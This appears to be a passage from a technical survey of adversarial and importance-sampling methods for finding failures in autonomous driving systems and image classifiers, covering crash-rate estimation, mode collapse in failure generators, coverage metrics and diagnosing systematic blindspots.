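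Some safeguards exist. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, and the one for the humanoid was built to give higher values to poses unlike any in its training data. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the number of episodes needed. None of these safeguards removes the 1/ε problem for failures the predictor misses. If the predictor gives an overlooked condition its lowest value, that condition appears in the tests no more often than in random testing. In the example, finding a crash on the overlooked road takes about 13,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 in random testing.

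Newer work tries to improve the proposals or limit the error. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows how a proposal can waste many of its tests on the improbable region between two groups of failures. The paper instead searches among the inputs of a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts simple random numbers into realistic conditions and can also run in reverse. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimate whose error stays within a stated limit, with a stated confidence, after a finite number of tests. Any such guarantee must restrict the weights, because otherwise a failure missing from the sample could have an arbitrarily large weight.

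### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes harder when the adversary controls traffic throughout an episode, because the episode's weight is then a product of ratios, one for each vehicle's action at each time step. If each of 200 steps contributed a factor of 1.1 or 0.9, the weight could range from 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁸, and a few episodes would dominate the estimate.

Feng, Liu and their colleagues at the University of Michigan avoid this by letting the surrounding vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time. They make one vehicle more likely to do something dangerous only at critical moments, when a crash is possible. If a driver in that position would normally cut in once in 10,000 times and the test raises this to once in 10, a crash after the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. Each moment without interference multiplies the weight by 1, so the weights stay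 manageable.

The group trains the adversary vehicles for these moments with dense reinforcement learning, which it published in *Nature* in 2023. In ordinary training, nearly every time step comes from uneventful driving and contains no information about what causes crashes. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the researchers remove the long stretches of responsible driving and keep the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version in which the software deletes the uncritical states from each episode, joins the critical ones and passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened chain. If only 4 of 1,000 steps are critical, the adversary learns from those 4.

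Michigan Engineering reports that the method cuts the required test miles by 99.99 percent, a factor of 10,000. The same article gives a factor of 1,000 and an acceleration of "thousands of times", so the gain probably varies with the setting. The evidence comes from a real automated car driving among virtual vehicles on test tracks, not public roads. The tests took place at Mcity, an artificial town in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track in Ypsilanti.

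To recognise a critical moment, the software has to predict how the tested car would react. It has no access to the car's internal workings, so it uses a stand-in driver model, which has the same role as the predictor f and can miss failures in the same way. Yang and colleagues showed this in simulated overtaking. When they tested a driver model using a more cautious stand-in, the estimated crash rate never converged to the true one. The stand-in avoided crashes that the tested driver would have had, so the tests seldom included the situations that led to them.

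Combining three stand-ins with different driving styles solved the problem for all three drivers that Yang and colleagues tested. Random testing needed 70 to 157 million simulations to reach a set precision, and the combination needed 1.9 to 5.7 million. Adjusting the share of each stand-in to the tested driver lowered this to between 1.5 and 3.7 million. The test somewhat favored the method, because one of the tested drivers was identical to one of the stand-ins and another was a recalibrated version of it. But testing the third driver, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, still took 43 times fewer simulations than random testing. Their proof that the learning converges assumes that the stand-ins together cover every critical state of the tested car, which a tester can't verify for a black box.

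### A crash rate for an open-source driving system

The group has since estimated the crash rate of a complete driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, choose the adversary's actions with a formula instead of a trained network. At each time step, they calculate for every nearby vehicle

natural probability of a manoeuvre × chance that it causes a crash

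and add up the results over all its possible manoeuvres. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary, and its dangerous manoeuvres become more likely. The chance of a crash comes from a model of a human driver, which stands in for the tested system.

The estimate can be no more accurate than the model of natural traffic behind it. Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to learn from, so Liu and colleagues imitate human error by giving each simulated driver a small probability of briefly ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours. They then adjust the error probabilities until the simulated crashes match real statistics. Their simulated humans crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the probabilities to produce it.

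*Part II* of the study (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of Mcity. From about 3,500 episodes, it estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the same software, or about 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The simulation also counts contacts below 5 miles per hour, many of which would probably never be officially recorded, but this can hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

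Autoware crashes too often to be a demanding test of the method. It crashes about once every 330 miles, so random testing would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 simulated miles. Importance sampling matters much more for a system about as safe as a person, which would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than a human driver.

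The choice of stand-in would also matter more for such a system. In roundabouts, Autoware often kept going when it had the right of way and reacted only once the other car was in its path. A human stand-in might slow down earlier, in which case the test would treat the situation as harmless and not make it more frequent. This matters little when the tested system crashes every few hundred miles, but the test could miss a rare failure of the same kind.

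Liu and colleagues also drove a real car with Autoware around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles. The car crashed into several of them, but the laps were too few and too short to yield a failure rate. On the track and in the simulation, the software received the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. A Tesla that relied on its own sensors passed all ten staged tests with a dummy car and a dummy child. Even if the tests were a random sample of such encounters, they would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

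## Whether the adversary finds every kind of failure

A reward for failure alone gives an adversary no reason to look for a second kind of failure once it has found a first. As an extreme case, Uesato and colleagues prove that the adversary that finds a failure soonest tests the single worst condition repeatedly. If f(x) is the chance that the agent fails under condition x, and x* is the worst condition, then every test has at most an f(x*) chance of failure. Any adversary therefore needs at least 1/f(x*) tests on average to find a failure, and repeating x* takes exactly that many.

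Even a tiny advantage in speed is enough to eliminate variety in the failures an adversary finds. Suppose that a driving policy crashes in 90 percent of tests with a low sun and in 80 percent of tests with a certain kind of cut-in. Repeating the low sun produces a crash after 1.11 tests on average, and alternating between the two takes 1.12, so the fastest adversary never tries the cut-in.

The fooling rate has the same bias. If a detector misses objects in both overhead and backlit views, an adversary that proposes only overhead views scores 100 percent. An adversary that proposes both kinds, and sometimes a view just outside them that the detector handles correctly, might score only 90 percent, even though it finds both kinds of failure.

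Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor can be wrong, so they run only the condition with the highest predicted risk in each random sample. Larger samples bring the search closer to the single worst condition. In their tests, samples ten times as large made the search 1.7 times faster in driving and 2.4 times faster in humanoid control, in the median case. Samples a tenth as large made it more than four times slower.

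### The spread of BBGAN's proposals

Hamdi and colleagues present BBGAN as a way to learn the distribution of failures, which should give a fuller view of an agent's weaknesses than single examples do. Figures in their supplement test this claim. For each method, they calculated the standard deviation of each scene parameter across the proposed tests, then averaged these values over the parameters. For a parameter that ranges from −1 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.577 if the proposals are evenly spread and 0 if they are identical.

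| Method | Detection | Straight line | One turn | Navigation | 5-anchor track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.584 | 0.194 | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.552 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.548 | 0.087 | 0.528 | 0.439 | 0.568 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.492 | 0.014 | 0.268 | 0.700 | 0.486 |
| BBGAN | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.137 | 0.202 |
| BBGAN, boosted | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.003 |

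In detection, BBGAN's proposals had about a fifth of the spread of random ones. Boosting reduced the spread further in every task. On the driving task with one turn, boosted BBGAN made the policy fail every time with a spread of 0.001, so it proposed nearly the same camera position and weather in every test. Yet the policy had failed this task in 19.5 percent of the random settings in the original pool.

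A method can fool the policy every time without narrowing its search this much. On the navigation task, Gaussian process regression also fooled the policy 100 percent of the time, but with a spread of 0.700, compared with 0.058 for Boosted BBGAN. A spread above 0.577 means that many values lay towards opposite ends of their ranges, so some settings that cause failure are far apart. If Boosted BBGAN's proposals form one cluster, a block extending two standard deviations either side of its centre covers about 0.16 percent of the possible settings, whereas about 46 percent of random settings made the policy fail.

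Low spread alone doesn't prove mode collapse, because the failures may really lie close together. Suppose that they fill a share m of a box with d dimensions and form one solid block. A generator that covers the block evenly then has a spread of about

0.577 × m^(1/d)

With three parameters and one failing setting in a million, the formula gives a spread of only 0.006, so a spread that small would be a sign of complete coverage. When 19.5 percent of settings fail, as in the one-turn task, the formula gives 0.33, well above BBGAN's 0.104 before boosting.

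The row for the single Gaussian is stronger evidence of collapse. Hamdi and colleagues fitted this bell curve to the same 100 failures that BBGAN learned from. Its widths come from those failures, so they must have had a spread of roughly 0.55 in detection and 0.53 in the task with one turn. BBGAN's generator reproduced only about a fifth of that spread. Some of the 100 tests probably failed by chance, and a good generator would leave them out, but nothing in BBGAN's training identifies them.

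High spread doesn't prove coverage either. A generator that alternates between two scenes, with every parameter at −0.9 in one and 0.9 in the other, has a spread of 0.9 but finds only two failures. Spread also counts proposals that the agent handles well, which is why random sampling scores so high. To measure coverage, a tester has to compare the proposals with failures found in some other way.

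### Four checks against collapse

Hamdi and colleagues list four precautions against mode collapse:

1. They compare generated scenes with their nearest neighbours in the training set.
2. They plot the generated parameters and look for variety.
3. They check that the average standard deviation is not zero.
4. They look at the images and race tracks that the parameters produce.

The nearest-neighbour comparison detects copying from the training set, not a lack of variety. A generator that always proposes the same new scene would pass, since that scene is not in the training set. The standard deviation check rules out only generators whose scenes are all identical, and boosted BBGAN passes it with a value of 0.001.

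The plots are more useful. For example, Hamdi and colleagues show 250 camera and light positions on a sphere around a car, where a tight cluster would be obvious. But plots of one parameter at a time can hide missing combinations, and none of the plots shows which failures are absent. Looking at the pictures is less reliable in the detection test because the software picks a random 3D model for each image, so two scenes with nearly identical parameters can look quite different.

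BBGAN left many known failures out of its training set, and none of the checks uses them. Counting how many of these failures lie close to a generated scene would have measured coverage without new simulations.

### Rewarding variety with an entropy term

One remedy adds variety to the adversary's objective. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for camera positions from which an image classifier mislabels an object. They first trained a neural radiance field on 100 images of each object. This is a network that can then render the object from new positions. Six numbers, three rotations and three shifts, describe the camera position v. The adversary learns a probability distribution p(v) that maximises

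average loss of the classifier + λ × H(p)

where H(p), the entropy, is the average of −log p(v). It is high when the distribution spreads over many positions and low when it concentrates on a few. Without this term, the best distribution is a single point, because the average loss over several positions can never exceed the loss at the worst one. The constant λ determines how much loss the adversary will give up for variety.

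Dong and colleagues measured variety by the standard deviation of each camera parameter. The table shows results for the classifier ResNet-50 on 100 objects.

| λ | Errors on views drawn from the distribution | Errors on the central view | Standard deviation of yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 4.6° |
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 98% | 15.7° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 21.6° |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 98% | 22.2° |
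| 1 | 77.0% | 92% | 23.9° |

At λ = 0.01, the range of yaw angles (rotation to the left or right) was almost five times wider, but the error rate fell by only about three points. The central view also became slightly more effective, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the search exploring more and getting stuck less often. Raising λ to 1 mostly added views that the classifier recognises, because the entropy term rewards spread whether or not the extra views cause errors.

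The learned distributions still covered only a small share of the possible views. At λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of each of the six parameters was about a fifth of that of a uniform distribution over its range, the same fraction as for BBGAN in the detection test. For yaw, which could take any value in a full circle, the uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 104 degrees. Random views fooled ResNet-50 54 percent of the time, so most of the failing views must lie outside the learned distributions.

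ViewFool describes the bad views of an object with one bell curve, which can widen but can't split to reach a second region. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, mapped ResNet-50's loss over yaw and pitch and found several separate peaks. Their method, GMVFool, keeps the entropy term but uses a mixture of K bell curves:

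p = ω₁ N(μ₁, σ₁²) + … + ω_K N(μ_K, σ_K²)

Each of GMVFool's bell curves has its own centre μ, width σ and weight ω. An indirect test of variety compared two classifiers, one trained on GMVFool's views and the other on ViewFool's. On new views chosen by ViewFool, the GMVFool-trained classifier recognised 59.8 percent and the ViewFool-trained one 55.1 percent. On views chosen by GMVFool, the figures were 59.6 and 58.8 percent. If ViewFool's single bell curve had missed many important weaknesses, the gap on GMVFool's views should have been larger.

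### Steering the search away from known failures

An adversary that draws its tests from a mixture of bell curves can cover several kinds of failure, but after training it may not. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, show this with a simulated cyclist at a junction in CARLA. The adversary chooses the cyclist's starting position and velocity, four numbers in all. When it was trained with a policy gradient, one curve ended up with nearly all the weight. The adversary learns from its own tests, so once one curve does well, the others produce few tests from which to improve.

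Their alternative has two parts. The generator is a normalizing flow. Because it can run in reverse, from a scenario x to the random numbers z behind it, it can calculate the probability of any scenario:

p(x) = p(z) × |∂z/∂x|

The last factor corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x.

A separate sampler looks for new training examples. It moves each candidate in the direction that increases

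c(x) = r(x) − γ × p(x)

where r(x) is the risk, which rises as the cyclist and the car come closer together, and γ is a constant. Suppose that two starting positions have risks of 0.9 and 0.8, that γ is 0.5, and that the generator gives the first a density of 1 and the second a density of 0. Their values of c are then 0.4 and 0.8, so the sampler favours the second position. As the generator learns a group of failures, the search loses interest in it.

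| Method | Simulated tests for training | Collisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | 9% |
| Policy gradient, one bell curve | 1,000 | 97% |
| Policy gradient, mixture | 1,000 | 98% |
| Flow, random sampler | 100,000 | 100% |
| Flow, gradient-based Monte Carlo sampler | 1,000 | 100% |
| Flow, steered sampler | 3,000 | 100% |

The last two rows have the same collision rate, but the Monte Carlo version found only one group of failures. The steered sampler found several, but needed about 2,000 more tests. Ding and colleagues judged this from plots and gave no number for coverage. They also decided by eye when each method had run long enough, so the test counts are approximate.

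Their treatment of real traffic is less convincing. To favour plausible scenarios, they weight each training example by r(x) + β × q(x), where q is the density of similar cyclists in recorded traffic and β is a constant. Because they add the two terms, a very common scenario gets a high weight even when it is harmless. If they had multiplied the terms, a scenario would have needed to be both risky and plausible to get a high weight.

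### Sampling failures at their natural frequency

Delecki and colleagues do multiply the two. Their target, the likelihood-weighted failure distribution, is

p*(x) ∝ 1[the system fails under x] × p(x)

where p(x) is the natural probability of disturbance x and the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This target leaves no freedom to repeat one failure, because every failure has a fixed share.

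Their diffusion model takes a desired score as an extra input, and in each round they request scores between the failure threshold and the current cut-off. The model can therefore learn from near misses before it has seen many failures. On a two-dimensional test problem, the version without this input needed twice as many rounds.

Delecki and colleagues are also among the few to measure coverage directly. They ran random simulations until they had 1,000 true failures, then drew a neighbourhood around each one that extended to its fifth-nearest true failure. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated sample. A perfect sampler would score only about 0.97, because there is a probability of about (1/2)⁵ that the five points nearest a true failure all come from the random simulations.

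The table shows the two hardest tests: a simulated moon lander with noisy position and orientation readings, and a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. The cross-entropy method used a mixture of two bell curves.

| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | Diffusion model | 66.7% | 0.876 |
| Moon lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 0.031 |
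| Moon lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 68.7% | 0.981 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41.0% | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42.4% | 0.341 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate, but the failures it found were close to only 3 percent of the known ones. Low coverage is expected from a method designed to find the most probable failure, though it can't be seen from the failure rate. A search with low coverage hasn't always missed a separate kind of failure. The lander's failures form two distinct groups because it drifts off to one side or the other. Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups on the F-16, so low coverage there means that the adversary repeated a few examples from one broad family.

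The measure takes a lot of computation, because someone first has to find the reference failures by random sampling. For the lander, this took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. The measure is also poor at showing whether the adversary misses rare kinds of failure. A kind that makes up one in 1,000 failures has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the 1,000 reference failures, and missing it would lower the coverage by about 0.001 at most.

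In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the method to a car that always approaches a junction from the south, with varying starting positions and speeds. They compared the method with a cross-entropy method that uses a single bell curve.

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions, random noise | Collisions, diffusion | Coverage, diffusion | Collisions, cross-entropy | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
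| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0.80 | 0% | – |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had better coverage throughout, but its efficiency varied greatly with the direction the other vehicle came from. When the vehicle came from the south, the model caused collisions about 150,000 times as often as random noise. When it came from the north, the model caused them only six times as often after 90 hours of training, so random testing might well have been the better choice there. When it came from the west, more than half of the known collisions had no generated sample nearby.

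Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between failure rate and coverage, since a model that tries unusual disturbances will sometimes try harmless ones. In the 2026 truck test by Warner and colleagues, a diffusion model also caused far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but the collisions it caused were more probable. The test did not measure coverage.

### Keeping one failure of each kind

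Quality-diversity search builds variety into its records. The tester chooses a few features that describe a test or its outcome, such as the camera's height and the side on which the car is hit, and divides their ranges into cells. For each cell, the search stores the test with the worst result so far. It creates new tests by altering stored ones, and a new test replaces an old one only if it falls in the same cell and does more harm. The usual total score is

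sum over all filled cells of the severity of the stored failure

Even a mild failure raises the total score if it fills an empty cell, but further copies of it add nothing. Maximising this score therefore rewards the adversary for searching outside regions it has already explored.

The method guarantees variety only in the chosen features. If the tester divides tests into cells by camera height and weather, two failures with different causes can fall in the same cell, and the search will keep only the more severe one. The share of filled cells is also hard to interpret, since a cell may be empty because it has no failures or because the search missed them.

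The 2026 robot-arm tester that uses quality-diversity search avoids fixed scene categories by comparing scenes that the policy responds to similarly. Jain and colleagues, also in 2026, measured variety by counting the skills that their adversary's questions tested. Counting skills is easier than Delecki and colleagues' measurement, but the total number of skills on which the model fails is unknown.

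### What an unsuccessful search proves

In two of the searches described above, the cross-entropy method found no failures even though failures existed. It found none on the moon lander, although the lander fails in about one of every 1.8 million random tests and the diffusion model made it fail in two tests out of three. It also found none at the junction when the other vehicle came from the south. A tester who used only the cross-entropy method might have concluded that both systems were safe.

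If N random tests produce no failures, they support a guarantee that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This requires that the tests are independent, the agent doesn't change, and conditions are drawn as often as they occur in the setting the claim covers. If tests are drawn evenly from the allowed ranges of scene parameters, the limit applies only to the share of that parameter space that fails. A limit on the failure rate also doesn't limit the number of kinds of failure, because a rate of 0.1 percent can consist of one kind or fifty.

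When some tests fail, Uesato and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality. The true failure rate exceeds the measured one by t or more with a probability of at most

exp(−2Nt²)

For t = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, N has to be about 1.5 million. If no tests fail, 3,000 are enough to establish the same limit. If the tester measures average cost instead of a failure rate, and costs range from 0 to a, the required number of tests is proportional to a². If a crash costs 100 million times what an ordinary trip is worth, the tester therefore needs 10¹⁶ times as many tests.

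An adversary's tests don't meet these conditions, because the adversary chooses them deliberately. If a trained generator proposes 250 independent scenes and the agent passes them all, the tester can conclude that the agent fails in less than about 1.2 percent of that generator's proposals. The result doesn't put a limit on how often the agent fails in other scenes.

Mixing in random tests restores a guarantee. Suppose that each test has a probability η of being a random draw and that the adversary chooses the rest however it likes. If the agent always fails in some region with natural probability m, the chance that all N tests miss it is at most

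(1 − ηm)^N

Finding no failures in 2,000 tests, half of them random, rules out such regions above about 0.3 percent. If all 2,000 tests had been random, the limit would have been about 0.15 percent. The adversary's 1,000 tests may reveal much rarer failures, but if they find none, they add nothing to the guarantee.

If a tester collects n independent failures at their natural frequencies, a kind that makes up a share s of all failures will be missing from the sample with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. With 1,000 failures, the tester has at least a 95 percent chance of seeing any particular kind that makes up at least 0.3 percent of all failures. This calculation doesn't hold for samples from a learned generator, because they follow the failure distribution only approximately and may omit the kind in question.

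Stronger conclusions require assumptions about the agent. If its score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two settings, then a setting with a score above ε + L × r has no failure within distance r. A dense enough grid of such results would prove that the agent never fails in the box. With eight parameters and ten values for each, the grid has 100 million points, and some settings are still 0.28 from the nearest grid point. L is also unknown for a black box. It may be very large for a neural network, since tiny changes to an image can reverse the network's output.

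Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the classifier. Their method, ViewRS, averages the classifier's answers over many views with random noise of standard deviation σ added to the camera position. If the most likely class has an average probability of p_A and the runner-up p_B, the averaged classifier gives the same answer for every camera position within a distance of

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

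where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this distance is about 0.13. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample of views, so the result holds with a stated confidence. It covers only the averaged classifier, which needs a 3D reconstruction of the object to render the additional views. A car that sees an unfamiliar object through one camera has no such reconstruction, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the ordinary classifier it would have to use.

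## From failing inputs to a diagnosis and a repair

An engineer can turn a list of failures into a diagnosis only by describing a group of conditions, comparing the failure rate inside the group with the rate outside it, and confirming the difference on examples that the search did not select. Suppose an adversary finds 100 images in which a detector misses a truck, and 60 of them show the truck from above. If 60 percent of all the tested images were overhead views, the detector failed at the same rate on overhead views as on the others, so these failures don't show that it has particular trouble with overhead views.

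### What makes a failure systematic

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a "blindspot" as a set of images that share a concept a person can understand and that the classifier handles much worse than other images. This excludes a random collection of errors, which has a failure rate of 100 percent but no shared concept, and a group that is easy to describe but no harder to classify than the other images.

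The failure rate inside a group follows from the group's share of the failures and its share of the tests:

failure rate in the group = overall failure rate × (share of failures / share of tests)

Suppose a detector fails 37 percent of random tests, and overhead views make up 20 percent of the tests but 30 percent of the failures. The failure rate is about 56 percent for overhead views and 32 percent for all others. The 20 and 30 percent figures must come from tests drawn without regard to the score. An adversary may keep proposing overhead views simply because one of them worked early on, so its proposals can't be used to estimate these figures.

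Some conditions are hard for any system. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, therefore rank each group z by

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

where R_f is the classifier's average loss on the group and R_B is the lowest average loss that any classifier could achieve there. A group of nearly black images may have a high R_f, but its R_B is high too, so it ranks low.

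Fresh examples are necessary because a search is designed to return errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises 90 percent of images of zebras with people. If a search returns only the other 10 percent, an engineer could conclude that the classifier fails on every such image. The engineer has to collect new images that fit the description, regardless of how the classifier labels them, and measure the failure rate on those. About 100 fresh images of each kind are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 56 percent from one of 32 percent.

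### The weaknesses inferred from BBGAN

Hamdi and colleagues concluded from BBGAN's scenes that YOLOv3 tends to miss most kinds of object when the camera looks down on them from the front or the rear. Strong reflections off the surface also made failures more likely. Colour mattered little, although the generator tended to produce colours close to the background. They identified the camera's height and pitch as the driving policy's weakness and the weather as the least important factor. The racing drone failed at very sharp turns. Tracks with only three anchor points can hardly contain such turns, so the generator placed the gates close together on those tracks instead.

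All of these groups can be described, but Hamdi and colleagues do not report failure rates inside and outside them. Their tests on single 3D models come closer to a diagnosis because they vary only the camera's angles together with either the light or the pole.

The random scenes in these studies suggest that the pole makes the detailed motorbikes harder to detect. YOLOv3 missed them in 10 to 13 percent of random scenes without the pole and 37 to 40 percent with it. But it missed the simple car less often with the pole (58.0 percent) than without it (70.4 percent). Hiding part of a car is unlikely to make it easier to detect, so this difference probably comes from the light, which varied only in the tests without the pole. Rendering the same scenes with and without the pole would have isolated its effect.

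Hamdi and colleagues also took the scenes that BBGAN had learned on one 3D model and tried them on another. A weakness that applies to cars in general should appear on both. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

| Learned on | Tested on | Camera and light: BBGAN | Camera and light: random | Camera and pole: BBGAN | Camera and pole: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | Detailed car | 0.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
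| Detailed car | Simple car | 90.4 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 58.0 |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike A | 0.8 | 10.4 | 90.8 | 37.2 |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike B | 3.2 | 13.2 | 94.0 | 39.6 |
| Detailed motorbike A | Simple motorbike | 95.2 | 53.2 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Detailed motorbike B | Simple motorbike | 64.8 | 53.2 | 100.0 | 52.0 |

They conclude that most of the attacks transfer to similar models and that those learned on detailed models transfer better. The results for camera and light are less favourable. The views that fooled YOLOv3 on the simple car 96.4 percent of the time never fooled it on the detailed car, although random views did so about a quarter of the time. In all three transfers from a simple model to a detailed one, BBGAN's views were easier for the detector than random ones. The weakness BBGAN found on the simple models therefore seems specific to those models,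 not general to cars or motorbikes. The scenes with the pole transferred much better between motorbikes, so partial occlusion is the better supported diagnosis.

### Reading importance from narrow samples

If a factor matters, the failures should cluster at certain values of it, whereas the values of a factor with no effect should vary as much among the failures as among random tests. An engineer can therefore judge a factor's importance from a sample of failures, but only if the sample covers the failures well.

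BBGAN's samples were too narrow to show which parameters mattered. In the driving task with one turn, the parameters' standard deviations averaged 0.001 after boosting, so none of them, including the weather's, can have exceeded 0.003. From this sample, the exact weather would seem as critical as the camera's height. Before boosting, the average was 0.104, so the weather's standard deviation can't have exceeded 0.312, about half the average in random sampling.

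The conclusion about the weather may still be right, since the policy had trained in several kinds of weather. The 1,000 random settings in the original pool would be better evidence than the generator's proposals, because their weather was drawn independently of the camera's position. Any clear difference in failure rate between sunny and rainy settings would therefore be due to the weather. With ten kinds of weather, the pool would have about 100 settings of each, enough to reveal a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points but not a difference of 5.

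Controlled variation is more sensitive than comparing groups. The tester repeats each route with the same camera position and changes only the weather, so differences between camera positions can't obscure the weather's effect. This also helps identify the cause of a failure. If overhead views in a dataset usually have strong light, for example, comparing groups can't show whether the view or the light causes the failures. Changing only the light shows whether the light is responsible.

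But changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when several factors change together. Metzen and colleagues generated images of minivans and gave them to ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier. It still recognised the minivan when they changed its size, its colour, the weather or the background one at a time. When they combined the changes, generating rear views of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, it labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. Snowplows are often orange and often photographed in snow, and a rear view hides the plow that would distinguish them from minivans.

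Metzen and colleagues looked for such interactions using functional analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a score among single factors, pairs of factors and larger groups. For snowplows, they needed at least three factors together to explain most of the variation.

### Planted weaknesses

A tester who finds three weaknesses in a real detector can't tell how many others it has. Researchers can get around this by planting known faults in a model and checking whether the search finds them. They can then count the faults the search misses and those it wrongly reports.

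Shu and colleagues did this by leaving views out of the training data. They trained ResNet34 on images taken from at most 30 degrees above or below the object, while the examiner could go up to 90 degrees in either direction. The recurrent version of the examiner still controlled all nine settings and had no information about the gap. The researchers then used t-SNE, which places similar data points close together on a flat map, to plot 100 random images of cans and 100 that the examiner had chosen by step 250. The errors formed two large regions, one of views from above and one of views from below.

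The examiner thus recovered both blind regions, but this was a fairly easy test. The missing angles make up two thirds of the elevation range, so uniformly random tests over that range would land in them two thirds of the time. A can seen from directly above is also just a disc, which even a classifier trained on all views might get wrong. Running the examiner on such a classifier would have shown how much of the pattern was due to the missing views.

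Mislabelling training images creates weaknesses more reliably than leaving data out, because a classifier may still handle views it wasn't trained on. Plumb and colleagues do this with SpotCheck, a framework that draws simple pictures of shapes and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. They mislabel chosen groups of training pictures, such as those with both a square and a circle, to create blindspots. They made 100 combinations of dataset and model this way, each with one to three blindspots. They confirmed that the networks were about 99 percent accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them.

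Because they know every blindspot, Plumb and colleagues can calculate two scores for a method that proposes groups:

- The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the proposed groups cover.
- The false discovery rate is the share of proposed groups that don't belong to any true blindspot.

Suppose a model has three blindspots and a method proposes five groups. Four of the groups together cover two of the blindspots, and the fifth matches none. The discovery rate is then 67 percent (two of three blindspots), and the false discovery rate is 20 percent (one of five groups). Nobody can calculate the false discovery rate for an ordinary model, because a group that matches no known weakness may reveal a real weakness that nobody had noticed.

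Metzen and colleagues avoid training by starting with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and using it to tell cars from trucks. They then alter the decision rule so that it tends to classify cars matching three chosen descriptions, such as a colour, background and body type, as trucks. Their search ranked the planted combination at or near the top of 100 possible combinations, as long as it generated at least 16 images for each.

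Planted faults are the best available check on a diagnostic tool, but they are easier to find than many real ones. In all three studies, the fault lies in a factor that the researchers chose, and in two of them the search already varies that factor. A real weakness may depend on something that nobody thought to include. SpotCheck's blindspots are also extreme, with accuracy close to zero inside them and close to 100 percent outside. A tool that finds them may overlook a smaller difference, such as a real detector missing 56 percent of objects in one group and 32 percent elsewhere.

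### Searching for groups instead of single failures

Some methods test whole groups from the start. Metzen and colleagues' search, PromptAttack, works as follows:

1. The tester lists the factors that matter for the application, such as viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, with the possible values of each.
2. The software selects combinations of values and writes each one as a text prompt.
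3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes 16 pictures for each prompt.
4. The classifier labels the pictures, and the software ranks the combinations by the median confidence in the correct class.

The median prevents a few bad pictures from deciding the result. In the minivan test, PromptAttack tested 1,230 of the 18,720 combinations, chosen so that every set of values for any three factors appeared at least once. This search can still miss a failure that needs four or five particular values, although in the snowplow case such a search found a strong combination of five.

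Naming the factors in the prompt also improves coverage. When Metzen and colleagues asked the generator only for "an image of a car", some of the 100 combinations of colour, background and type each made up less than 0.01 percent of the pictures. When they named the combination in the prompt, each one made up at least 0.5 percent, where an even spread would give 1 percent.

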